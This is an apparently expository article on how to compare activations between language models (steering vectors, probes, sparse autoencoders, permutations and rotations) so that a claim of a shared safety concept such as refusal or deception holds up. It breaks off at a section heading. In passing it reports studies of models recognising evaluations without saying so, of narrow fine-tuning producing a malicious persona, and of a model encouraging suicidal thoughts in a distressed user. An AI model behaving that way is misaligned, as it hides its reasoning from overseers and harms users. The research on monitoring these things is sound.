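# Which maps between AI models justify saying that they share a safety-relevant concept

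## Activations, directions and the maps that compare them

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, the last of which yields a probability for every possible next token. Interpretability researchers study the intermediate vectors. They often report that two models share a feature, meaning that both represent something, such as refusal or deception, in the same way. These reports matter to developers because a deception monitor built for one model would be far more useful if it also worked on the next.

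The vectors inside two models do not match number for number, even where the models behave alike. Saying that the models share a feature therefore means ignoring some differences between their internals. A researcher decides which differences to ignore by choosing a *permitted class*, the set of maps between the two vector spaces under which the spaces count as the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about representations is incomplete until this class is specified. A wide class makes a match easy to find, but the match establishes little because few properties stay the same under every map in the class.

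### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at a given layer and token while it processes a text. The vector's length is the model's width, which is 768 in the small version of GPT-2. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the activation of most interest is usually the residual stream. This is a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds its output to. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that the model's components share.

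Activations can carry information that the model's answers leave out. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the residual stream of six open-weight models at the last token of ordinary user requests and benchmark items. At each model's best layer, a single direction separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random pair of examples, one of each kind, in the right order; guessing gives 0.5. Yet on an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had identified the prompt as a test.

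Researchers use "direction" to mean a vector in activation space that they take to represent a concept. They have several ways of finding one.

### Steering vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change behaviour. The usual recipe, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out in general form, is the difference in means. It takes one set of prompts that show the wanted behaviour and another that show the unwanted one, and subtracts the average activations:

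v = mean(wanted) − mean(unwanted), and then h → h + αv,

where h is an activation and the number α sets the strength. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a version of this recipe to the character that a chatbot plays. They prompted three models to act out 275 roles, and subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average when each model answered as its normal self. Pushing activations away from the normal end made the models readier to adopt other identities. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted in that direction turn by turn and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts; holding its activations within a fixed range along the axis mitigated the harm.

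A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes the score w·h + c, where w is a weight vector, h is the activation vector and c is a constant, and flags the text when the score passes a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averages w·h over all tokens in a prompt. Probes require little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. However, those trained on short prompts generalized poorly to long ones, and Kramár and colleagues turned to more elaborate designs before Google deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

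Steering vectors and probes both start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it has two halves:

encoder: f = σ(Eh + c), decoder: ĥ = Df + g.

The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each entry of f is a *latent*, a number that measures how strongly one learned feature is present. The matching column of D is that latent's decoder direction, and the decoder adds up the active directions to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping f sparse. Each latent therefore has a row of E that detects the feature, much as a probe would, and a column of D that adds the feature to ĥ, much as a steering vector would add it to an activation.

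In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples such as insecure code makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They compared GPT-4o's latents before and after such training and ranked them by how much their activation had increased. One latent near the top responded to what they called a toxic persona. Adding its decoder direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activations suppressed such answers.

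### Why coordinate 17 has no counterpart

Comparing two models of equal width coordinate by coordinate is unreliable, because a coordinate's index is only a label. If someone swaps coordinates 17 and 402 of the residual stream, and makes the same swap in every weight matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, all outputs stay the same, but whatever coordinate 17 carried is now in coordinate 402.

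The same trick works with a rotation, which mixes all the coordinates at once. If h is a row vector, Q a rotation matrix and W the next weight matrix, then (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, because QQᵀ is the identity. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses this cancellation to show how the following weights absorb a rotation. Only the normalization step between the stream and those weights can prevent this. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a small transformer with a normalization step that treats all directions alike, then rotated its weights at random. Its test loss was about 3.02, and the rotation changed it by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random starts.

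Some coordinates do stand out after training, though. Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer of an ordinary model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the axes were random. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. But Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so the random starting weights determine which ones become extreme, and their indices won't generally match between two models.

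### Four classes of map

Let h and h′ be the activations of two models on the same text, and suppose for now that both have width d. Most of the maps from h to h′ that researchers have tried fall into four classes, each of which contains the ones before it.

A *signed permutation* reorders coordinates and may flip their signs:

h′ᵢ = sᵢ h_π(i), with each sᵢ equal to 1 or −1 and π a reordering of the indices.

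Under this class a single neuron in one model has to correspond to a single neuron in the other.

A *rotation* is an orthogonal map. Reflections count as rotations here:

h′ = Qh, with QᵀQ = I.

Coordinates may now blend into one another, but the cloud of activations keeps its shape exactly.

An *affine map* multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant shift:

h′ = Ah + t, with A invertible.

The map can stretch the cloud of activations along one direction, compress it along another and slant it. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call such maps the most general group of transformations that researchers typically consider. A must be invertible because otherwise the map could collapse whole directions to zero, and it would no longer be an equivalence.

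A *nonlinear map* is any map that is not affine, usually a trained neural network:

h′ = F(h).

The widest permitted class also includes these. For the class to define an equivalence, F must at least be one-to-one, so that different activations remain different.

| Permitted class | Single coordinates | Lengths | Angles | Straight lines and linear readability | Distinctness of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
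| Signed permutations | Yes, up to order and sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invertible affine maps | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-to-one maps, nonlinear ones included | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A "no" in the table means that some map in the class destroys the property, though others may preserve it. An affine map fitted between two models may be nearly a rotation and so nearly preserve angles, but that is a finding about that particular map. There are also useful intermediate classes, such as maps that combine a rotation with a shift and one overall change of scale, which Yao and colleagues treat as a separate class. These maps preserve the angle between two directions but not absolute length, so a steering strength such as α = 2 loses its meaning.

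### How steering vectors and probes transform

Suppose two models' activations match under an invertible affine map, h′ = Ah + t. What happens to a steering vector? The recipe in the second model averages the mapped activations, and the shift cancels:

v′ = mean(A·wanted + t) − mean(A·unwanted + t) = A(mean(wanted) − mean(unwanted)) = Av.

The map also preserves the effect of steering. Adding αv to h and then applying the map gives A(h + αv) + t, which equals h′ + αAv, the result of mapping h first and then adding αAv.

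A probe has to satisfy a different condition, namely that its score on every text stays what it was. Call the new weights w′ and the new constant c′. The requirement is

w′·(Ah + t) + c′ = w·h + c for every h.

The left side equals (Aᵀw′)·h + w′·t + c′. Matching the terms in h gives Aᵀw′ = w, and therefore

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, with c′ = c − w′·t.

So a steering vector transforms by A and a probe by the inverse transpose of A. The difference is easy to miss because both are lists of d numbers and code stores them the same way.

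In a toy model with two-dimensional activations, the first coordinate represents deception and the second represents formality. The steering vector for deception is v = (1,0), the steering vector for formality is u = (0,1), and the probe for deception is w = (1,0). A second model's activations are the first model's after a shear by the matrix A with rows (1,1) and (0,1), which adds the second coordinate to the first.

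The map leaves the deception vector unchanged at Av = (1,0) and sends the formality vector to Au = (1,1). The inverse of A has rows (1,−1) and (0,1), and its transpose sends the probe to w′ = (1,−1). A text with activation (3,2) in the first model has a deception score of 3. In the second model its activation is (5,2), and the new probe gives 5 − 2 = 3. The new probe also still scores 1 on the transformed deception vector and 0 on the transformed formality vector.

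But the angles have changed. They are usually measured by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The cosine between v and u has risen from 0 to 1/√2, about 0.71, and the cosine between v and w has fallen from 1 to the same value. A researcher who looked only at cosines would conclude that deception and formality are independent in the first model and entangled in the second, even though every reading is the same in both.

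Every rotation Q preserves these cosines, because (Qv)·(Qu) = vᵀQᵀQu = v·u, and because the inverse transpose of Q is Q itself, so the two laws coincide. For example, rotating the plane by 45 degrees takes v and w to (0.71, 0.71) and u to (−0.71, 0.71), and the cosines remain 0 and 1.

Mixing up the laws matters in practice because many studies use a difference in means as a probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes such a probe among its deception detectors, and Heidari and colleagues score prompts and steer models with the same vector. In the sheared model, the difference in means is again (1,0), which gives the text above a deception score of 5 instead of 3 because the score now includes formality. Using probe weights to steer also fails. Adding the weights (1,−1) to an activation of the sheared model has the same effect as adding (2,−1) in the first model, which doubles the added deception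 and reduces formality.

Turning a probe into a steering vector requires choosing an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no conversion that works without an inner product respects all invertible linear maps. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a particular inner product for this conversion, so their cosines depend on that choice.

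Both transformation rules apply in the final layer of a language model. The probability of a next token depends on the product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, multiplying the token vectors by A and the context vectors by its inverse transpose leaves these products unchanged. Similarly, under an affine map, an SAE's decoder directions transform by A and its encoder rows by the inverse transpose, and the latents keep their values once the biases are adjusted for the shift. However, the reconstruction error is a length, and shearing changes lengths, so an SAE trained from scratch on the sheared activations would weigh its errors differently and could learn a different dictionary.

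Even within a single model, a low cosine between two steering vectors may not mean that they have different effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted steering vectors for five traits by two methods. The two vectors for each trait had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but classifiers scored the steered texts almost alike. Some of that agreement could be because neither vector changed the text much.

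### Models of different widths

Most pairs of models that people want to compare differ in width, so the definitions above must be adjusted for them. For example, GPT-2 small has width 768 and GPT-2 medium has width 1,024. No permutation pairs up all their coordinates, and no matrix between the two spaces has an inverse. A linear map from the larger space to the smaller sends at least 256 independent directions to zero. If it sends the larger model's deception direction to zero, the smaller model will appear to lack the concept. A map from the smaller space to the larger can preserve every length and angle, but it reaches only a 768-dimensional subspace.

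If the two models' widths differ, one option is to equalize them first, for instance by padding the shorter vectors with zeros. Another is to compare the models without a map, by running the same texts, called *anchor inputs*, through both and checking whether texts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. The result may not hold for other texts.

A third approach fits two affine maps, an upward map from the smaller model's space to the larger model's and a downward map back, and trains each to approximately invert the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of models from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. To move an SAE from the small model to the large one, they applied the upward map to its decoder directions and the downward map to its encoder. This follows the two laws above,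 with the downward map replacing the missing inverse. The transferred SAE could detect and write features only within a subspace of the large model's space whose dimension was at most the small model's width.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a model's prediction loss rose when they mapped its activations into the other model's space and back. For the smaller model, the loss rose by less than 1% in all three pairs. For the larger model, it rose by 1.4% in the GPT-2 pair and by 13% between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The GPT-2 figure suggests that most of what the larger model uses on ordinary text fits in the smaller model's narrower space. It is weaker evidence about a direction that matters only when someone asks for something dangerous, because mapping into the smaller space could remove that direction while hardly changing the average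 loss on ordinary web text.

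## What it means to say that two models share a concept

Suppose a team reports that two chatbots share a structure in which the direction for refusal is nearly at right angles to the direction for harm. A shear would change that angle, so the team has to name the class of maps it permits before anyone can check the report. Yao and colleagues want every such claim to name this class and three other things, plus the site in the model where the activations come from.

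### The four parts of a claim

They call the four parts G, M, F and P. G is the permitted class of maps, which must also form a group, meaning that it contains the inverse of each of its maps and the result of applying any two in turn. M is the kind of object that represents the concept, such as a vector with a length, a line with no length, a probe or a subspace. F is the procedure that produces the object from activations, and P is the property that the researcher claims the object has.

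For the two chatbots, G could be the rotations combined with shifts and one overall change of scale. M would be pairs of lines. F would be the difference in means, taken once between refused and answered prompts and once between harmful and harmless prompts. P would be "the lines are within five degrees of a right angle". The site might be the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the prompt.

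Two conditions tie the parts together. For every map g in G,

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m),

where φ stands for the model's activations on all texts and m for the object. The first equation requires that changing coordinates and then extracting the object gives the same result as extracting it and then changing coordinates. The difference in means passes for every affine map. Principal component analysis, which picks the direction along which activations vary most, passes only for rotations, shifts and uniform scaling, because stretching the space along some other axis can make that axis the winner. The second equation rules out affine maps as the group for the chatbots, since a shear changes the angle.

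An analysis with several steps is only as general as its most restrictive step, unless the researcher shows that the whole analysis is more general. The object being studied can also change between steps. Yao and colleagues give the example of a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues reported a single direction for refusal. Arditi and colleagues added a difference-in-means vector to activations, where its length matters, and also removed the activations' component along the vector's line, where only the direction matters. Both interventions worked, but one is evidence about a vector and the other about a line. This change of object seems less serious than the one involved in steering with a probe's weights, since a vector determines its line.

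The site matters because the freedom to change coordinates differs from place to place. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and only the product q·k affects the output. If someone multiplies all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose, the products stay the same and so does the residual stream, but the angles between keys change. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines, can therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest replacing the cosine with

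d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ.

This is the mean squared change in q·k when one key takes the other's place, and it comes out the same in both models.

They conclude from such cases that G must also contain every change to the activations that the architecture allows without a change in output. A researcher may choose a larger group but not a smaller one.

### Whether one model's geometry is a fact about it

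One could object that a developer who monitors a chatbot monitors the one set of weights it has, so it doesn't matter that other weights would compute the same function with different angles. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry is a fact about the developer's model. But they reply that it is specific to those weights and the training that produced them, and that anyone making a more general claim must show that the geometry stays stable across training runs.

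For a monitor on a single deployed model, the objection seems right. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that no steering operation on a frozen model can carry out such a change of coordinates, because the change requires new weights in the next layer. The angles the developer measured will therefore stay the same. This reasoning does not carry over to a claim that two models share a concept, which covers two sets of weights and usually leads to a prediction about a third. The geometry may still recur across models, because training favors some equivalent weights over others, as Elhage and colleagues' extreme coordinates suggest. If an angle comes out the same in ten runs with different random starts, a researcher can rely on it for an eleventh run of the same kind, even if the model's function does not determine it.

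Researchers cannot declare rotations and shifts to be the group everywhere, because the architecture allows more at a query or key. Some may also object that the scheme only relabels assumptions that existing work already makes, as when Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes independent concepts orthogonal. Yao and colleagues answer that naming the inner product makes a vague disagreement definite. They cite Golechha and colleagues, who argue that directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal anyway, so orthogonality may reveal little about what a model has learned.

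### Two senses of strength

Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest group of maps under which it remains true. If a flat boundary in activation space separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, a flat boundary still separates them after any invertible affine map. Such a map can change the angle between two directions, so the finding about the boundary is stronger in this sense than a finding about the angle.

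A match between two models gets weaker as the class grows. The two cases have different logical forms:

- property: for *every* g in G, P gives the same answer for g·φ as for φ;
- match: for *some* g in G, g·φ₁ is close to φ₂.

Enlarging G makes "every" harder to satisfy and "some" easier. At width 768, a rotation has 294,528 adjustable numbers and an affine map has 590,592. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues (2019) that if a sample has no more texts than the width, and the activation vectors are linearly independent within each model, then some invertible matrix maps one model's activations exactly onto the other's. A team that compares two models of width 4,096 on 1,000 prompts, with one activation vector per prompt, will therefore normally find a perfect linear match, whatever the models have learned.

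The two senses become connected when someone uses a match to apply a finding about one model to another. The only properties that a match under G guarantees will transfer are those that every map in G preserves.

A property can be preserved by a large group of maps and still be uninformative. For example, every one-to-one map preserves the fact that different texts have different activations, but this is true of most networks, including many untrained ones. The size of the group measures only how little a finding depends on coordinates, so a researcher still has to ask whether the finding could easily have been false.

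### Recurrence and correspondence

The term "shared direction" covers two kinds of result. *Recurrence* means that applying the same method to each model separately yields a working direction in both. *Correspondence* means that a map fitted between the models carries one model's direction to a direction that works in the other. Recurrence involves no map, so it can hold for two models whose activations have no systematic relation. It is also easy to achieve unless the test for "works" is demanding, because subtracting one average activation from another always yields some vector.

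Correspondence is more demanding, but a careless choice of anchor inputs can make it automatic. Suppose a researcher computes steering vectors v and v′ from the same harmful and harmless prompts in two models, and then fits an affine map to those same prompts by least squares. Write rᵢ = h′ᵢ − (Ahᵢ + t) for the error on prompt i. Least squares forces

Σ rᵢ = 0 and Σ rᵢhᵢᵀ = 0, and so Σ rᵢ(w·hᵢ + c) = 0 for every w and c.

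If some linear score w·h + c equals 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one, the map's errors sum to zero within each set. The map then sends one model's average for each set exactly to the other model's average, so Av = v′ even if the map fits individual prompts badly. If the score is only close to 1 and 0, Av is approximately equal to v′. Correspondence therefore adds to recurrence only when the researcher fits the map to texts other than those used to define the direction.

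### Two models that refuse the same prompts

Even a genuine correspondence doesn't establish what the models have in common. Two features might respond to the same inputs, have the same effect on behaviour, or stand in the same relations to other concepts, and one of these can hold without the others.

Two models could refuse exactly the same prompts on a benchmark even though one refuses when it detects harm and the other when it detects a topic on a forbidden list, such as weapons or drugs. This would happen if the benchmark's designers took all the harmful prompts from the listed topics and all the harmless ones from cooking and travel.

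| Kind of sameness | On the benchmark | On other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | Yes | No. A question about disposing of old ammunition safely triggers only the topic feature; a request for a letter to trick a grandmother out of her house triggers only the harm feature |
| Same effect on behaviour | Yes, strengthening either feature causes refusal | Yes |
| Same relations to other concepts | Hard to tell, since harm and topic always occur together | No. One feature is related to cruelty and fraud, the other to chemistry and firearms |

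Steering experiments test how a feature affects behaviour, and here they would find the two models' features alike on any prompt. They would show that each model has a feature that causes refusal, but not what activates it.

The usual recipe can hide this difference. Suppose both models represent harm and topic with the same activation, h = (harm, topic), but the first refuses when the harm coordinate exceeds 0.5 and the second when the topic coordinate does. Every benchmark prompt is at (1,1) or (0,0), so the difference in means is (1,1) in both models. The two activation spaces are identical, so the map between them belongs to even the strictest permitted class. The vector (1,1) also passes all three comparisons, because it gives the same score to every text in both models, makes both refuse when added, and forms the same angles with other directions. But the second model will still write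 the letter to the grandmother, because the models differ in the weights applied to the activations. Adding (1,0) to the activation of a harmless prompt would reveal the difference, since only the first model would then refuse.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, raises a related problem with model stitching, which feeds one model's mapped activations into another. The map can use directions that don't affect the first model's behaviour, so a successful stitch does not show that the two models do the task in the same way. In the example, the second model would rely on topic information that the first never used for refusal. Grant instead learns a rotation for each model, swaps only the part of the rotated activations that should carry a given variable, from each model to the other, and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted.

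### The philosophers' version of the question

Philosophers argued about shared concepts in neural networks long before language models. Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space and that similar concepts lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that "close together" makes sense only within one space. They argued that comparing two minds requires first knowing that their spaces have the same dimensions, with the same meanings, which raises the original problem of shared meaning.

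Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that the networks' dimensions do not have to match. Their method measures the distance between each network's representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists of distances. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling either network's representations does not change the result. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colours, using four encodings of the input. With three hidden units, networks that had the same encoding but different random starts correlated above 0.87. In a later experiment, the average correlation between networks with three to ten hidden units was 0.934 when they shared an encoding.

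Their evidence for agreement across different "sensory systems" is weaker. Networks trained on three of the encodings correlated above 0.8, but the distances between the raw inputs were already correlated under those three, at nearly 1 for one pair of encodings and about 0.6 for the others. The fourth encoding, a serial number for each sample, was almost unrelated to the rest. In the later experiment, networks trained on it correlated only about 0.3 with networks trained on the colour measurements. Laakso and Cottrell thought this low correlation was probably due to reduced training.

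Churchland took the method as a full answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that the method compares brain states, not meanings. They imagine a small nervous system in which one pattern of activity causes flight, then place those neurons inside a bigger brain with their connections to one another intact. The same pattern may now do something else or nothing. The two refusing models are in this situation, which also bears directly on attempts to embed a small model's activations in a larger model's space. Fodor and Lepore also insist that when two things are merely similar, "there is always a respect in which x and y are similar". A permitted class of maps specifies the geometric respect, but someone still has to specify which texts and uses matter.

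Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues that matching geometry is enough for shared content when two networks give the same answers to the same samples, but that it isn't necessary. Two networks could sort inputs into the same clusters, with the same contents, and arrange the clusters differently. The argument that matching geometry isn't necessary is convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar worry from Calvo Garzón, that two people could know such different things about their grandmothers that their activation patterns for "grandmother" would be far apart, though both have the concept. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) gives a mathematical version. If one network responds to each picture as another responds to that picture's mirror image, both can do equally well on tasks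 that treat mirror images alike, yet their lists of distances can differ.

Sufficiency is harder to accept for safety purposes. The refusing models give the same answers on the benchmark and have identical geometry, but the harmful prompts there are also the ones on forbidden topics, so the benchmark can't show which of the two concepts a model represents. A developer cares about the prompts where harm and forbidden topic don't coincide. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues make a similar point empirically about comparisons of vision networks with primate brains, where they trace contradictory findings to the mistaken inference that similar geometry implies a similar mechanism.

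### How small and how large the permitted class may be

If the choice of class matters this much, can anything constrain it? One argument sets a lower bound:

1. A claim about what a model represents should hold for all weights, within the same architecture, that compute the same function.
2. Some changes of weights alter the activations and leave every output unchanged.
3. A property that such a change can destroy does not hold for all those weights.
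4. So the permitted class must include the maps that these changes produce.

Some changes to a model's weights undoubtedly leave every output unchanged. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites a 2017 precedent in which Dinh and colleagues rescaled a network's weights. This changed the measured sharpness of the network's loss, meaning how steeply errors rise as the weights move, without affecting how well the network generalized. The third premise is true by definition. The objection about a single trained model casts doubt only on the demand that a claim hold for all equivalent weights, which a researcher can replace with a demand for stability across training runs.

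The restriction to one architecture matters more than it seems to, because the lower bound depends on it. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) derives a wide lower bound, all invertible linear maps, from the fact that a following linear layer can absorb any of them. In a transformer's residual stream, a normalization step usually comes first, and because it divides by a length, the linear layer can't absorb most of these maps. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a network that multiplies the residual stream by a different number at each depth and still computes the same function, but that network needs an extra multiplier on the path around each block, which a standard transformer lacks. If networks with such additions counted, there would be no reason to exclude one with an added layer that bends the space in any reversible way and another that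 unbends it. The lower bound would then include every reversible map, and the only property left in the table of preserved properties would be that distinct inputs stay distinct.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard technical conditions, models with identical behaviour have final-layer activations that differ by an invertible affine map. For the last layer of such models, the class of allowed maps therefore needs to be no wider than the invertible affine maps. The theorem does not cover models that behave alike only on a benchmark.

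The argument for an upper bound uses untrained models:

1. A model with random weights lacks the concepts that training produces.
2. A wide enough class contains a map that matches a trained model to an untrained one.
3. A match that an untrained model would also pass is no evidence of a shared concept.
4. So the permitted class must exclude such maps.

The first premise needs care because random weights do not erase the input. An untrained model gives different tokens different vectors, so a probe might well detect the word "bomb" in it. A match on that property would be real, but it would not result from training. The second premise is true, most plainly for flexible nonlinear maps. If a finite set of texts has distinct activations in each model, some one-to-one map always sends each activation to its counterpart. A linear map can do the same when there are no more texts than dimensions.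 Whether a class of maps is too wide therefore also depends on the number of anchor inputs.

The conclusion therefore does not follow. An uninformative match is a reason to add a control, not to ban the class of maps. One such control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained model and score both maps on new texts. Banning the class could also contradict the lower bound. At a query site with 128 dimensions, for example, the architecture can require the class to include all invertible linear maps. With 100 texts, those maps will match almost anything, so no class satisfies both bounds. A few thousand texts would remove the conflict.

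Neuroscientists also have to choose a class of maps when they compare brains, and *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes choosing it by experiment. The method is to find the strictest set of maps that predicts one animal's neural responses from another's as accurately as possible, then check that the maps still keep different brain areas distinct. For language models, training runs with different random starts could replace the animals, and untrained models or models known to follow different rules could replace the other brain areas. A class chosen this way would reflect the differences that arise by chance in training, which may include more than the architecture's symmetries. It would hold only for the kind of model in the sample, so a class calibrated on ten runs of one small model might be too strict or too loose for comparing models from two companies.

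## Permutations and rotations: matching neurons and matching angles

Researchers who list the coordinates that matter most for refusal or sycophancy in one model, and expect the list to apply to another, are relying on signed permutations, the strictest permitted class of maps. The evidence that coordinates match is strong for models descended from the same parent, but there is almost none for other models. The evidence for rotations is harder to interpret because the usual similarity scores can be high for reasons that have little to do with shared concepts.

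### Relabellings that a transformer allows

Each layer normalizes the residual stream before reading it, and the type of normalization determines which relabellings leave the model's outputs unchanged. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm, while GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

RMSNorm: hᵢ → γᵢhᵢ / r, LayerNorm: hᵢ → γᵢ(hᵢ − μ) / s + βᵢ.

Here r is the root mean square of the coordinates, μ is their mean, and s is their standard deviation. Each coordinate i has its own learned gain γᵢ and offset βᵢ.

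*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that a residual stream with LayerNorm allows any permutation of the coordinates, plus a sign flip of all of them together. With RMSNorm, each coordinate's sign can flip independently. For example, with gains of 1 and offsets of 0, RMSNorm turns the two-coordinate activation (3,4) into (0.85, 1.13) and (−3,4) into (−0.85, 1.13), which preserves the flip. LayerNorm turns both activations into (−1,1), so the flip is lost and no later layer can correct for it.

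The gains rule out other rotations. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1 and someone rotates the plane by 45 degrees. To have the same effect, the gains would have to become a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it, but RMSNorm stores only one number per coordinate. Two coordinates can mix freely only if their gains agree at every normalization step. Sweeney checked five public checkpoints (saved sets of weights) and found no such pair in any.

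An engineer can remove this obstacle by multiplying the gains into the weight matrices that read the normalized stream and then setting the gains to 1. This leaves the outputs unchanged. Because a rotation does not change r, the weights can now absorb any rotation. In a LayerNorm model, the engineer must also move the mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

The smallest permitted class of maps is therefore larger, and must include every rotation of the residual stream, because the model with absorbed gains and all its rotated versions have the same architecture as the original and compute the same function. Sweeney's narrower group applies to people who name coordinates in the weights as the developer stored them.

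### Matching by absolute correlation

If someone relabelled a model's coordinates and lost the record, a researcher could recover the relabelling from activations. The method is to run the same texts through both versions and compute the correlation Cᵢⱼ between coordinate i of the first and coordinate j of the second. A standard assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing π that maximizes

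Σ |Cᵢ,π(i)|,

and the sign of each matched correlation shows whether that coordinate was flipped.

The absolute value is essential. Suppose two coordinates have correlations of (−0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.8) with the coordinates of the relabelled model. Each coordinate belongs with the one of the same index, with its sign flipped. The plain sum of correlations is −1.7 for that pairing and 0.2 for the wrong one, so a method that maximizes the plain sum picks the wrong one. Sweeney proves that if the coordinates are uncorrelated and half the signs are negative, such a method gets only about half the pairs right, however many texts it uses. On models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that Sweeney had relabelled, this method recovered 49.4% to 49.9% of the permutation, while matching by absolute correlation recovered all of it.

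Anything a researcher moves between the two versions also stops working if the signs are omitted. Sweeney took an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, that classified the sentiment of sentences with an accuracy of 0.945 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and moved it to a relabelled copy of the model. Its accuracy was 0.944 with the correct signed permutation, but 0.523 with the same permutation without signs, about the same as with no adapter (0.525). In a similar test on TinyLlama, steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal had almost exactly the same effects after the move, although the ten largest coordinates of each vector were at almost entirely different indices.

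These tests confirm the algebra and show that a list of ten "refusal coordinates" is useless without the labelling. They are not evidence that two models share a concept, because the second model is the first with new labels.

### Descendants and strangers

The results for models that developers trained depend on ancestry. When Sweeney matched a base model to further-trained versions of it, 96.2% to 100% of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same index, with a positive sign. This pattern is reliable enough to identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on every coordinate. It matched a sibling of that parent on 91.5% of coordinates and a model from the previous Qwen generation on 0.2%.

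Fitting a map between such relatives can make things worse. Sweeney applied an SAE from Qwen2.5-1.5B to the mathematics version of the same model. The reconstruction error was 0.67 with the coordinates unchanged, 0.82 after a fitted permutation, 0.94 after a fitted signed permutation and 1.12 after a fitted rotation, where 1 is about as bad as always predicting the mean. Results for steering vectors were mixed. A developer who wants to know what fine-tuning did to a model should probably start with the inherited coordinates and fit a map only if they fail.

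Matching by coordinate fails between models from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney fitted maps between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored them on held-out text by R². A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than predicting the mean, and a negative score means worse than that.

| Map from one model's activations to the other's | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Same index | −0.97 |
| Permutation | −0.74 |
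| Signed permutation | −0.72 |
| Rotation | 0.15 |
| Linear map with a penalty on large weights | 0.47 |

The scores come from held-out text, so the wider classes of maps did not do better merely because they have more parameters. The two models share structure, but it isn't organized by coordinate.

A few coordinates did have stable partners. Sweeney kept only those that had the same partner and sign on several kinds of text, including encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code. These were 28 of 896 coordinates (3.1%) for the smallest Qwen pair, 15 of 1,536 (1.0%) for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and 10 of 2,048 (0.5%) for two versions of TinyLlama. To test whether the negative signs were real, Sweeney pushed a coordinate in one model and its partner in the other and compared the changes in the models' next-token scores. For the ten negative pairs in the smallest models, strong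 pushes produced changes with an average correlation of 0.185 when they followed the fitted sign and −0.010 when they ignored it. So the partners are real, but even these selected ones have only loosely similar effects, and they are far too few to support a claim that two separately trained models share a safety feature coordinate by coordinate.

### Three comparisons that ignore rotation

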